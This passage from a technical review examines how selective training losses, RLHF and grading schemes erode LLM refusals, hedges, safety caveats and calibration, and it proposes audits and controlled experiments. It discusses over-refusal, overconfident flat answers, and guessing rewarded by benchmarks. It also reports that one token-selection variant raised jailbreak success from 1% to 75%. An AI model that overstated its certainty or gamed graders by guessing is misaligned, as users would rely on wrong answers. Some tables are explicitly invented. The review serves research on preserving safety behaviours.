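Warnings have less protection, because the loss keeps risk words whether the student or the teacher prefers them. The paper includes a separate teacher prompt for harmless requests, which forbids refusals and safety disclaimers. If the student would write "dangerous" and this teacher would not, the student learns to leave out the warning. That would improve its over-refusal score, because the measure counts an answer with an unwarranted warning as a failure. Useful caveats could disappear along with needless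 ones, and the reported tests would not distinguish them.

### Restricting the loss to fifty vocabulary items

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) computes the loss at every token position, but over only 50 vocabulary items at each, much as PACT does. Its teacher is a copy of the model with a "refusal direction" added to its internal activations, which makes the teacher refuse both harmful and harmless requests.

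To find the 50 items, the researchers let the teacher refuse 160 harmless requests, eight times each. At each of the first five or seven tokens, they computed log(p_teacher / p_original) for the whole vocabulary, and the 200 highest-scoring items got one vote. The 50 items with the most votes form the set S. The student then writes responses to 100 harmful requests, and the loss at each position is

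Σ p_S(v) log(p_S(v) / p_T(v)), summed over the items in S.

The table shows average attack success on seven safety benchmarks and the average score on five general ones.

| Model | Attack success before | After | General score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.6% | 1.5% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
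| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

The Qwen models improved clearly and the Llama models only slightly. All four already refused most harmful requests, so the method strengthened an existing behaviour. Applying the loss to the whole vocabulary instead lowered the average of the maths and coding scores by a further 0.4 to 3.9 points.

The sum leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, so it is not a true divergence. If the teacher gives the 50 listed tokens a combined probability q, the loss is lowest when the student gives them q/e, or about 37% of q. Rescaling the listed probabilities to add up to 1 reduced attack success on three of the four models, but it also lowered general ability by as much as 4.8 points.

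One failed variant is the most direct evidence that a bad choice of tokens can destroy refusals. Li and colleagues built the token list from responses by the original Llama-3-8B instead of the steered teacher. Paragraph breaks dominated the list, and training on it raised attack success on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%. The teacher still refused everything, but the loss covered the wrong part of its predictions, and the student learned to insert blank lines. The collapse was this severe only on Llama-3-8B, which the researchers attribute to that model's shallow safety training.

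### Entropy or disagreement?

Suppose the teacher refuses a harmful request and the student doesn't. At the first token, the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.98 and "Sorry" 0.01, while the teacher gives "Sure" 0.01 and "Sorry" 0.95. The student's entropy is about 0.11, so a rule that selects by entropy would drop the position. The divergence is about 4.4, so a rule that selects by disagreement would very probably keep it. *Finding the Evidence* reports the same pattern in maths, where entropy selection almost never picked tokens on which the student was confident and the teacher strongly disagreed.

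The table extends the comparison to other cases. It is an inference from the formulas.

| Situation | Selection by student entropy | Selection by disagreement | What the student learns if the token stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher refuses, student is confident in complying | Drops it | Keeps it | To refuse |
| Teacher refuses, student is unsure how to begin | Keeps it | Keeps it | To refuse |
| Both refuse confidently | Drops it | Drops it, but restores it if the student drifts from a fixed teacher | Very little at first |
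| Teacher hedges, student is confident in a flat statement | Drops it | Keeps it | To hedge |
| Student is in doubt, teacher has seen the answer | Usually keeps it | Keeps it | To stop expressing doubt |

Selecting tokens where the teacher and student disagree is therefore the better way to teach refusals and hedges, but only if the teacher itself refuses and hedges. If the teacher has seen the answer, the same rule concentrates training on removing the student's expressions of doubt.

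Disagreement alone is also an imprecise way to choose tokens when only a few can be kept. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a change of phrasing from "approach" to "handle" had a divergence of 3.94, while two shifts towards refusal had 1.16 and 1.19, so a strict ranking would choose the change of phrasing first. In the maths experiments by Xu and colleagues, training on the top 10% of tokens by divergence alone gave a score of 74.3 on MATH-500, compared with 76.1 when the selection also required the student to be confident. A token where the teacher refuses and the student confidently does not would meet both conditions.

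The teacher's entropy is a less promising guide. *EGAD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight early in training to tokens on which the teacher is confident, and later to those on which it is unsure. A stock refusal with teacher entropy near zero would get a weight of 0.73 at first and 0.50 afterwards, so it would never drop out. But the weight doesn't depend on whether the student already refuses, and Xu and colleagues found that their teachers' entropy was close to zero almost everywhere.

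A position kept in the loss may still get only a weak correction. In the example above, forward KL pushes "Sorry" up by 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. Reverse KL scales its push by the student's probability for the word, so the push is only about 0.09. This may be why forward KL gave the best safety results in EOPSA, where the original models often complied with harmful requests. SafeSteer preserved more general ability with reverse KL, but its students already refused most harmful requests, so their refusal words were rarely as unlikely as in the example.

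Once a harmful response is so long that the teacher also continues it, the teacher and student largely agree, so little refusal signal is left for a rule that selects tokens by disagreement.

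## What else makes models hedge, warn and decline less?

A model can lose its hedges, caveats and refusals even when every token counts in the loss. Distillation from a teacher that has seen the answer can cause this, and reinforcement learning can leave a model overconfident. Raters and automatic graders can also give higher scores to answers that express no doubt, and developers can decide they want fewer warnings. Several of these often apply to a commercial model, so less cautious wording after training with a selective loss isn't enough to show that the loss caused it.

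### Confidence before and after human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains the language model to score well with it. The usual measure of what this does to calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

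where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model is 95% confident in half of its answers and gets 85% of those right, and is 60% confident in the other half and gets 56% of those right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.07.

The best-known example of post-training making calibration worse is GPT-4. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the model's calibration error on part of MMLU was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. Both figures come from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters A to D, so they don't show whether it said "I'm not sure" more or less often.

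*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes this kind of confidence from the confidence a model states in words, such as "I am 80% sure", and from behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another, and users see only the text. For example, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 stated when asked were much better calibrated than its token probabilities.

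Researchers also disagreed about which training stage was responsible. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and answers) damaged calibration significantly, and that RLHF afterwards made little further difference. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that models expressed more unwarranted confidence after RLHF than before.

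### What newer studies find

Poor calibration persists in models newer than the early GPT-4 models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports calibration errors of about 0.24 for Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and 0.21 for GPT-4o. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an error of 0.195 in a model trained with DPO, which further fine-tuning for calibration cut to 0.024. But a low calibration error doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the same paper, training on the calibration objective alone pushed the model towards random guessing, with an error near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

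*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) directly compared SFT, GRPO and DPO by training a copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each, on the same data from seven benchmarks. For classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For other tasks, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

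| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer gets more confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that SFT can repair calibration, but only weak evidence for their conclusion that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable. In their table, both methods lowered the calibration error, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy, and only DPO made the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The starting model had also already been trained with GRPO.

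It does show what the damage looks like. Before the SFT, most of the model's confidence scores were close to 0 or 1, which left it little internal basis for a word like "probably". The model looked up extra material whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, and raising that threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After the SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

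### Why the form of the loss still matters

Xie and colleagues' explanation for the good SFT result also bears on selective losses. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose the right continuation is "Yes" in 70% of similar cases and "No" in the rest, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of p. The average push on "Yes" under SFT is

0.7(1 − p) − 0.3p = 0.7 − p,

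which reaches zero when p is 0.7. Under DFT, each push shrinks in proportion to the probability of the word in the training text, so the average becomes

0.7p(1 − p) − 0.3p(1 − p) = 0.4p(1 − p).

That is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so DFT keeps pushing the model towards complete certainty. EAFT gives both words the same weight at a given position, so its balance point stays at 0.7.

This is an inference from the formulas, and it contradicts Wu and colleagues' suggestion that DFT improves calibration. If it holds in practice, DFT and reinforcement learning can both make a model overconfident, so finding overconfidence in a test wouldn't show which of them caused it.

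### Rewarding only correct answers

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of the reward. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. One version earned a reward only for correct answers. The other also lost reward when its stated confidence didn't match the outcome.

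| Version | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward reduced calibration error on the trained task, probably because the model was right more often. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. This modest rise is what one would expect if the model had learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

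The comparison between the two rewards is imperfect because the correctness-only version never practised stating a confidence during training. But the algorithm and the questions were the same, and the calibration error on the trained task differed by a factor of twelve, so what the reward measures clearly has a large effect on calibration.

There is little evidence about the models people use most. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe the check as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

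### Raters and reward models mark down doubt

Human feedback can affect a model's wording as well as its calibration (whether its confidence is accurate). In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) sorted phrases into "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain". In the GPT-3 family, the base and supervised fine-tuned models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model did the opposite. LLaMA-2's base and chat models differed in the same way.

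To find out why, the researchers tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities, using responses that consisted of phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, phrases expressing certainty 0.82 and phrases expressing uncertainty −1.86. The probability that a rater would prefer one response to another is usually modeled as σ(difference in scores). This implies that, at these average scores, a rater would prefer a plain statement to a hedged one with probability σ(5.89), or 99.7%.

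The preference data behind that reward model shows a much milder bias. Across four datasets, weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, texts with weakeners won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Plain texts also beat texts with strengtheners. So raters seem to prefer statements with no marker of confidence, and the reward model may have greatly exaggerated their slight preference against weakeners.

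Neither measurement is conclusive. The raters may have been rejecting weak answers that also happened to hedge, since the comparison doesn't hold the rest of the text fixed. The reward model scored fragments, which may be unlike anything in its training data. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* still supports the general finding, because its reward models gave higher scores to responses with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. Both studies date from 2024, and companies rarely publish the reward models behind their current assistants.

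Readers treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard trivia questions with the first words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer themselves. People relied on answers that opened with an expression of certainty nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements about as often. When the AI opened with an expression of uncertainty, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A model that learns to drop "I think" therefore sounds as sure to readers as one that says "I'm certain".

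The effect on trust can also last. In another version of the task, new participants answered 50 questions and got feedback on each decision. The AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions and used its markers correctly in the other 30. Participants' accuracy on the later questions averaged 86%, compared with 98% when the five early errors were needless hedges on correct answers.

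This bias can arise without a selective loss, since RLHF and ordinary DPO learn from whole responses. A selective method such as SePO could make it stronger.

### Why guessing pays

Grading can discourage a model from admitting ignorance even when the grader has no bias against hedges. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance.

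If a wrong answer instead lost c points, guessing would raise the expected score only when p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

Models will always get questions they can't answer, so this choice comes up often. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model should make errors even if its training data contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Whether it flags those answers as uncertain depends on post-training.

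The same arithmetic applies in reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. In the earlier GRPO example, with two correct solutions out of eight, an "I don't know" would have received an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer. If all eight had failed, their scores would have been equal and the model would not have been updated. So training discourages admitting ignorance on problems that the model sometimes solves, and this effect may then spread to problems that nobody could solve.

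A correctness reward gives "It's probably 1840" and "It's 1840" the same score. When a hedge follows the answer, the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel on average, as the earlier calculation showed. Such a reward should therefore reduce "I don't know" much more reliably than it reduces "probably".

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the first of these effects in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They had the model o3-mini make competition maths problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition contradictory. One altered problem is to work out how many words a speech should have, without being given its length. They checked 300 of the results by hand and judged 87% to be properly altered. For testing, they used 246 problems that people had verified.

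They then trained four models on about 40,000 ordinary maths problems with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that clips updates much as GRPO does. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. In this study, a refusal means that reply, not declining a harmful request.

After training, the models almost never admitted ignorance. Shi and colleagues report that refusal rates fell by more than 80% in some cases. That is a relative fall, and none of the models refused often to begin with. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

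Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those reversed the effect in three of the four models. Each cell gives the refusal rate after ordinary training, then after training that included the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems | Unanswerable factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 1%, 73% |
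| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 2%, 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 0%, 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 0%, 1% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended at 85% on the word problems, compared with 30% originally, so the mixture did more than restore the caution the model had lost. The behaviour also spread from maths to factual questions, but every question in the factual test was unanswerable, so the test can't show whether the model now also says "I don't know" to factual questions it could answer. On answerable maths, the same model's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems.

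The smallest model barely learned when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the data, but it reached about 90% when they made up 30%. A likely reason is that it rarely wrote "I don't know" before training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes. For the other models, 1% was not enough.

The runs with and without unanswerable problems used the same loss, so the loss doesn't explain the difference in refusals. PPO's clipping makes it slightly selective, but it clipped updates in both runs. Changing a tenth of the problems, and what counted as success on them, raised refusals from almost none to a large majority. Anyone who trains a reasoning model with a token-selective loss and sees it stop admitting when it doesn't know should check the problems and the reward before the mask.

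### What developers say they want

Some of the decline may be intended. Anthropic's document on Claude's behaviour treats unnecessary warnings, disclaimers and caveats as faults, but it also says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

Under OpenAI's 2025 specification, models should similarly express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. On medical, legal and financial questions, a disclaimer should be brief, make the model's limits clear and recommend a professional where appropriate.

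By these standards, a model that gives fewer disclaimers may have improved, but one that gives fewer well-placed hedges has got worse. A developer could reduce disclaimers by removing stock warnings from the SFT data, telling raters to mark them down, or writing a reward that penalises them. Each method would teach the model to leave these phrases out even if the loss included every token. But the training could overshoot and remove useful hedges too. Raters who learn to dislike "As an AI, I can't give medical advice" may also start to mark down "I'm not certain this dose is safe".

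Published guidelines describe aims, so they are weak evidence about what caused a particular drop in hedging, warnings or refusals. Checking deployed models can partly show whether their behaviour matches those aims.

### Fewer disclaimers, many referrals

Medicine is the best-studied case, but two studies of it seem to contradict each other. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of language models' answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) found that 97% of 908 responses from four models advised the user to consult a medical professional.

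The two studies counted different things.

| | Sharma and colleagues | Reis |
|---|---|---|
| What the study records | Whether the response says that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice | The highest level reached on a five-step scale, from no disclaimer to an urgent referral |
| "I am not a doctor", with nothing else | Counts as a disclaimer | Level 2 |
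| "See a doctor if it gets worse" | Does not count | Level 3 |
| "Make an appointment with your doctor" | Does not count | Level 4 |
| Questions | 500 common online health questions in five areas | 227 patient messages about undiagnosed symptoms |
| Models | 17 language models released from 2022 to 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all run on one day in July 2025 |

A response that says only "see a doctor if the pain gets worse" has no disclaimer by Sharma and colleagues' definition, but it counts towards the 97% in Reis's study. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in Grok 3's answers, while 89% of its responses in Reis's study contained an explicit or urgent referral.

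Reis's scale also misses some disclaimers. It records only the highest level in each response, so "I'm not a doctor, but you should see one" counts only as a referral. The study therefore can't confirm or contradict the decline that Sharma and colleagues report. Its questions also made referrals more likely, since every patient described undiagnosed symptoms. Questions about drug interactions or test results, which Sharma and colleagues included, might produce fewer referrals.

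All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent cases, so the referrals were not just a fixed closing line. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, mostly recommended an appointment for milder complaints and mostly urged immediate care for the most serious ones. GPT-4o rated the responses, and its agreement with two doctors ranged from moderate to substantial. Reis did not assess whether the medical advice was accurate.

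### How steady was the decline?

The fall from 26.3% to 0.97% was not entirely smooth. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety. The average was 12.4% for three models from 2023 and 7.5% for those from 2024.

Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 average. It included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, more than twice the rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo. If 7.5% is a simple average over the nine language models from that year, the other eight averaged about 1.3%. By 2024, most developers' models had apparently almost stopped including these disclaimers, while Google's practice varied between models.

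Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of medical-image answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model that added disclaimers to 27% of mammogram answers, 69% of chest X-ray answers and 26% of skin-image answers. A simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%. The share probably did fall, but by how much is uncertain.

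### Why neither study identifies a cause

Sharma and colleagues compared finished models from different companies and years. Those models differ in size, training data, reward models, guidelines and perhaps losses, and the companies don't publish enough to separate the effects of these differences. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tie the decline to particular design changes. They found that models that diagnosed images more accurately used fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Developers may have removed warnings as their models improved, but newer models could also be more accurate and less cautious for unrelated reasons. Reis measured each model once, so that study can't show change over time.

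The timing is also inconclusive. The largest yearly drop in the averages came between the 2022 and 2023 models, before OpenAI published the first version of its specification in 2024. OpenAI may already have been following similar rules internally, or the drop may only reflect the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and three other models.

Disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor" have nearly disappeared, while referrals such as "please consult a doctor" are frequent. Both are short, formulaic and irrelevant to a benchmark score, so a loss that discards stock phrases would be unlikely to remove one and keep the other. A rater, a data filter or a written policy could easily distinguish them. The pattern therefore fits a deliberate or preference-driven change better than a side effect of token selection.

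That is only suggestive. Nobody measured referrals in the 2022 models on Reis's scale, so they may have declined as well. An excess-loss rule would also make the same distinction if its reference model were trained on text full of referrals and free of disclaimers. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same data with the same reward, changing only the loss.

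## How can one test for damage and protect these words?

To test for damage directly, one could train copies of one model on the same data, changing only which tokens count in the loss, and then compare how often the copies refuse, warn and express doubt.

### Auditing the mask

A mask audit measures how many safety-relevant tokens a selection rule keeps. Researchers label the hedges, caveats and refusal openings in a sample of training responses, run the rule, and compute the share of each group that stays in the loss. They compare each share with the overall share and with the share for random words that are equally common in the data, because a low share for "probably" might only mean that the rule drops most words of that frequency. For refusal openings, the comparison words should also come from the first few positions of ordinary answers.

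The table shows an invented audit of 100,000 responses of 300 tokens each, under a rule that keeps 60% of tokens.

| Group | Tokens in the data | Tokens kept | Share kept | Share kept, comparison words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 30,000,000 | 18,000,000 | 60% | – |
| Hedges | 40,000 | 14,000 | 35% | 52% |
| Caveats | 60,000 | 33,000 | 55% | 54% |
| Refusal openings | 10,000 | 900 | 9% | 50% |

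This rule drops caveats as often as other words of the same frequency, drops hedges somewhat more often than chance would predict, and removes nearly all refusal openings. The audit should also report how many phrases keep their first word, because 900 kept tokens could be 180 complete five-token openings or 900 openings cut to one token each.

Rules such as DFT and EAFT weight tokens rather than dropping them, so the audit uses the average weight instead of the share kept. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for its own distillation loss, which gives safety-critical tokens higher weights. If a rule rescores tokens during training, the audit needs repeating at several checkpoints.

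Testing for damage to hedges, or protecting them, requires labeling them accurately. A word list is easy to apply, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides one that includes "seems", "perhaps" and "possibly". A language model can take context into account. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026), a language model found every hedge that human annotators had marked in 300 samples, and 97% of the hedges it reported were correct.

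Labelling errors usually make a rule look less selective than it is. Suppose a rule keeps 9% of refusal openings and 60% of ordinary words. If a tenth of the tokens labelled as refusal openings are really ordinary words, the rule will appear to keep 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 14%, of refusal openings.

Agreement between raters doesn't guarantee good labels. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters agreed on 92.5% of correctness labels, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers later relabelled 247 replies.

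### A precedent from coding habits

The closest existing experiment concerns programming style. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 4,000 coding conversations from ten synthetic users. Each user had one harmless habit, such as ending every statement with a semicolon. The researchers knew which tokens showed the habits, so they could compare a mask on those tokens with a mask on tokens to which a reference model assigned low probability, and with a random mask of the same size.

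The table gives the share of test tasks on which at least one of five attempts showed the habit, and the share on which at least one attempt worked.

| Tokens masked | Habit displayed | Task solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 35.0% |
| Only the labelled tokens | 1.0% | 39.2% |
| Surprising tokens | 1.3% | 38.3% |
| Equal number of random tokens | 8.5% | 37.8% |

Masking a recurring pattern from the loss almost entirely stopped the model from learning it, even though the pattern stayed visible in the context throughout training. The coding score did not reflect this failure. The result is good evidence that selective losses could keep a model from learning hedges and refusals. It provides little evidence about whether they could make a model forget them, because this model did not have the masked habits beforehand.

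The random mask accounts for about two-thirds of the habit's fall from 23.6% to 1.3%, so a comparison without it would have credited the selection rule with far too much of the fall. But another mask that ignored content and covered about a third of tokens left the habit at 19.8% in a single run. Researchers should therefore draw several random masks.

The same study supports auditing before training. Models generally showed the habit less when more of the labelled tokens were masked, and the share masked in a small labelled sample correlated above 0.92 with the share masked in the full training data. Tyagi and colleagues still recommend testing the trained model, since the share masked doesn't alone determine what it learns.

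### Four losses and two starting points

The main experiment would train each model in four ways:

1. with the full loss;
2. with the selective loss;
3. with a random mask that drops the same number of tokens;
4. with the selective loss, but always keeping the labelled tokens.

If the second model refuses less than the first and third, the choice of tokens is responsible. If the fourth model recovers, dropping the labelled tokens caused the damage. If it doesn't, the damage came from training on other tokens. In the invented audit, restoring 62,100 tokens for the fourth model increases the tokens in the loss by only about 0.3%, so a larger training signal could not explain a recovery.

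Random masks are already common in this field. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes one among its baselines, but its benchmarks cover maths, coding, instruction-following and general ability. Such a study could add tests of refusal and hedging without new training runs if the data contained the relevant wording.

Each loss should be tested on both a base model and an aligned model. A base model rarely refuses, so if it still refuses too little after training, it failed to learn the behaviour. An aligned model already refuses before training, and too few refusals afterwards mean that it forgot. Both runs should use the same training data, which should include refusals, caveats and hedges. The numbers below are invented refusal rates on harmful requests.

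| Starting model | Before training | Full loss | Selective loss | Random mask | Selective loss, labelled tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 90% | 55% | 88% | 89% |
| Aligned | 97% | 95% | 94% | 95% | 95% |

This pattern would mean that the rule prevents a model from learning to refuse but hardly affects one that already refuses. A developer who tested only the aligned model would miss the problem. Training on a second dataset without any refusals would be a harder test of whether the aligned model keeps refusing.

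A test set needs about 680 prompts per model to detect a fall from 90% to 85% with 80% power, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. HEx-PHI, with 330 prompts, would reliably detect only falls of about seven points or more. Each condition also needs several training runs with different random seeds.

Differences in learning speed could also confuse the comparison, because a model that has learned less may have forgotten less. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* reports a maths experiment in which the model solved 45.7% of competition problems when trained with the paper's mask and 35.0% with a random one. Researchers should therefore compare checkpoints with similar scores on the target task and include a full-loss run with a lower learning rate.

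### Measuring too little and too much

Every behaviour needs two measurements, because a model can score perfectly on one of them by always refusing or always hedging.

| Behaviour | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
| "I don't know" | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions not attempted |
| Hedges | Wrong answers stated flatly | Right answers hedged |
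| Caveats | Risky questions answered without a warning | Questions with no real risk answered with one |

XSTest and OR-Bench test for excessive refusal using harmless prompts with alarming wording. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) pairs safe and unsafe prompts of the same type and separates full refusals from partial ones, which helps when a model declines only part of a request.

The scoring method must not depend on the words under study. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) measures excess refusal by comparing the start of each response with a list of standard refusal templates. This could be seriously misleading here, because a selective loss may change how refusals begin without changing how often they occur. A judge that reads the whole response avoids this problem. *Jagged Judges* (2026) also instructs its judge to ignore caveats, warnings and apologies when deciding whether a response complies,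 which keeps a cautious answer from counting as a refusal.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) provides two suitable measures for testing responses to unanswerable questions. It reports how often a model admits that it lacks the answer and how often it attempts the questions it could answer. Its 300 unanswerable questions concern features added to the game Minecraft after the cut-off date of the documents available to the model, and 700 similar questions are answerable. Models get no credit for denying the premise. When asked about copper horse armour, for example, one model replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give zero protection, which sounds careful but is a confident error.

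Caveats have no equally established test. Sadi and colleagues asked 50 safety-relevant questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, and recorded whether each answer contained a warning. A second set of questions about harmless topics would reveal excess caveats. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overly cautious health answers can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

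### Why counting hedges is not enough

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 wrong. Before selective training, it hedges 120 of the wrong answers and 40 of the right ones. Afterwards, it hedges 64 wrong answers and 96 right ones. The total is 160 both times, but the model now hedges 16% of each group, so a hedged answer is no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

A better measure is the chance that a random wrong answer is more hedged than a random right one, counting ties as half. If each answer is simply hedged or not, this equals

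(1 + share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) / 2.

The score falls from 0.62 to 0.50, which is chance, in the example. Current models already score low. Sadi and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked both in full and with a key detail removed. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and the researchers' three-level hedging scale scored 0.56. Such models have little useful hedging for a selective loss to remove, so the experiment needs either many questions or a starting model that hedges well.

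Hedges can also be judged against the model's own confidence. Liu and Cohan define a marker's internal confidence as the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that marker. To estimate confidence in a sentence, they sample more answers to the same question and compute

confidence = 1 − share of the new answers that contradict the sentence.

If a model writes "perhaps" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the marker's internal confidence is the average, 0.8. The test is for whether the model uses the word consistently, though it may not mean what a human would mean by it.

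Across 13 models and 11 datasets, markers reflected the model's confidence with limited consistency. A marker's average confidence in one dataset predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from that dataset with an error of 0.08 to 0.16. On sentences from other datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Average confidence also varied little between markers, with a standard deviation within a dataset of only 8% to 29% of the mean.

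Most models ranked markers in a similar order across datasets, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but it didn't fall for Qwen3-1.7B. So for many models, the presence of a hedge carries more information than the choice between "possibly" and "likely".

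The study told models to hedge when uncertain, so it doesn't measure how often they would hedge unprompted. Its confidence measure also doesn't account for accuracy, so a model that repeats the same error every time counts as fully confident. The proposed experiment therefore needs to test hedging against both accuracy and the model's own consistency.

### Teaching a model when to hedge

A model that hedges badly needs better training examples, because preserving its current wording would also preserve its mistakes. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, create such examples from the model's own answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), samples ten answers to each question and measures how often the others contradict each one. It then adds a hedge according to a fixed table:

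| Confidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | Impossible |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Almost impossible |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | Unlikely |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | Somewhat doubtful |
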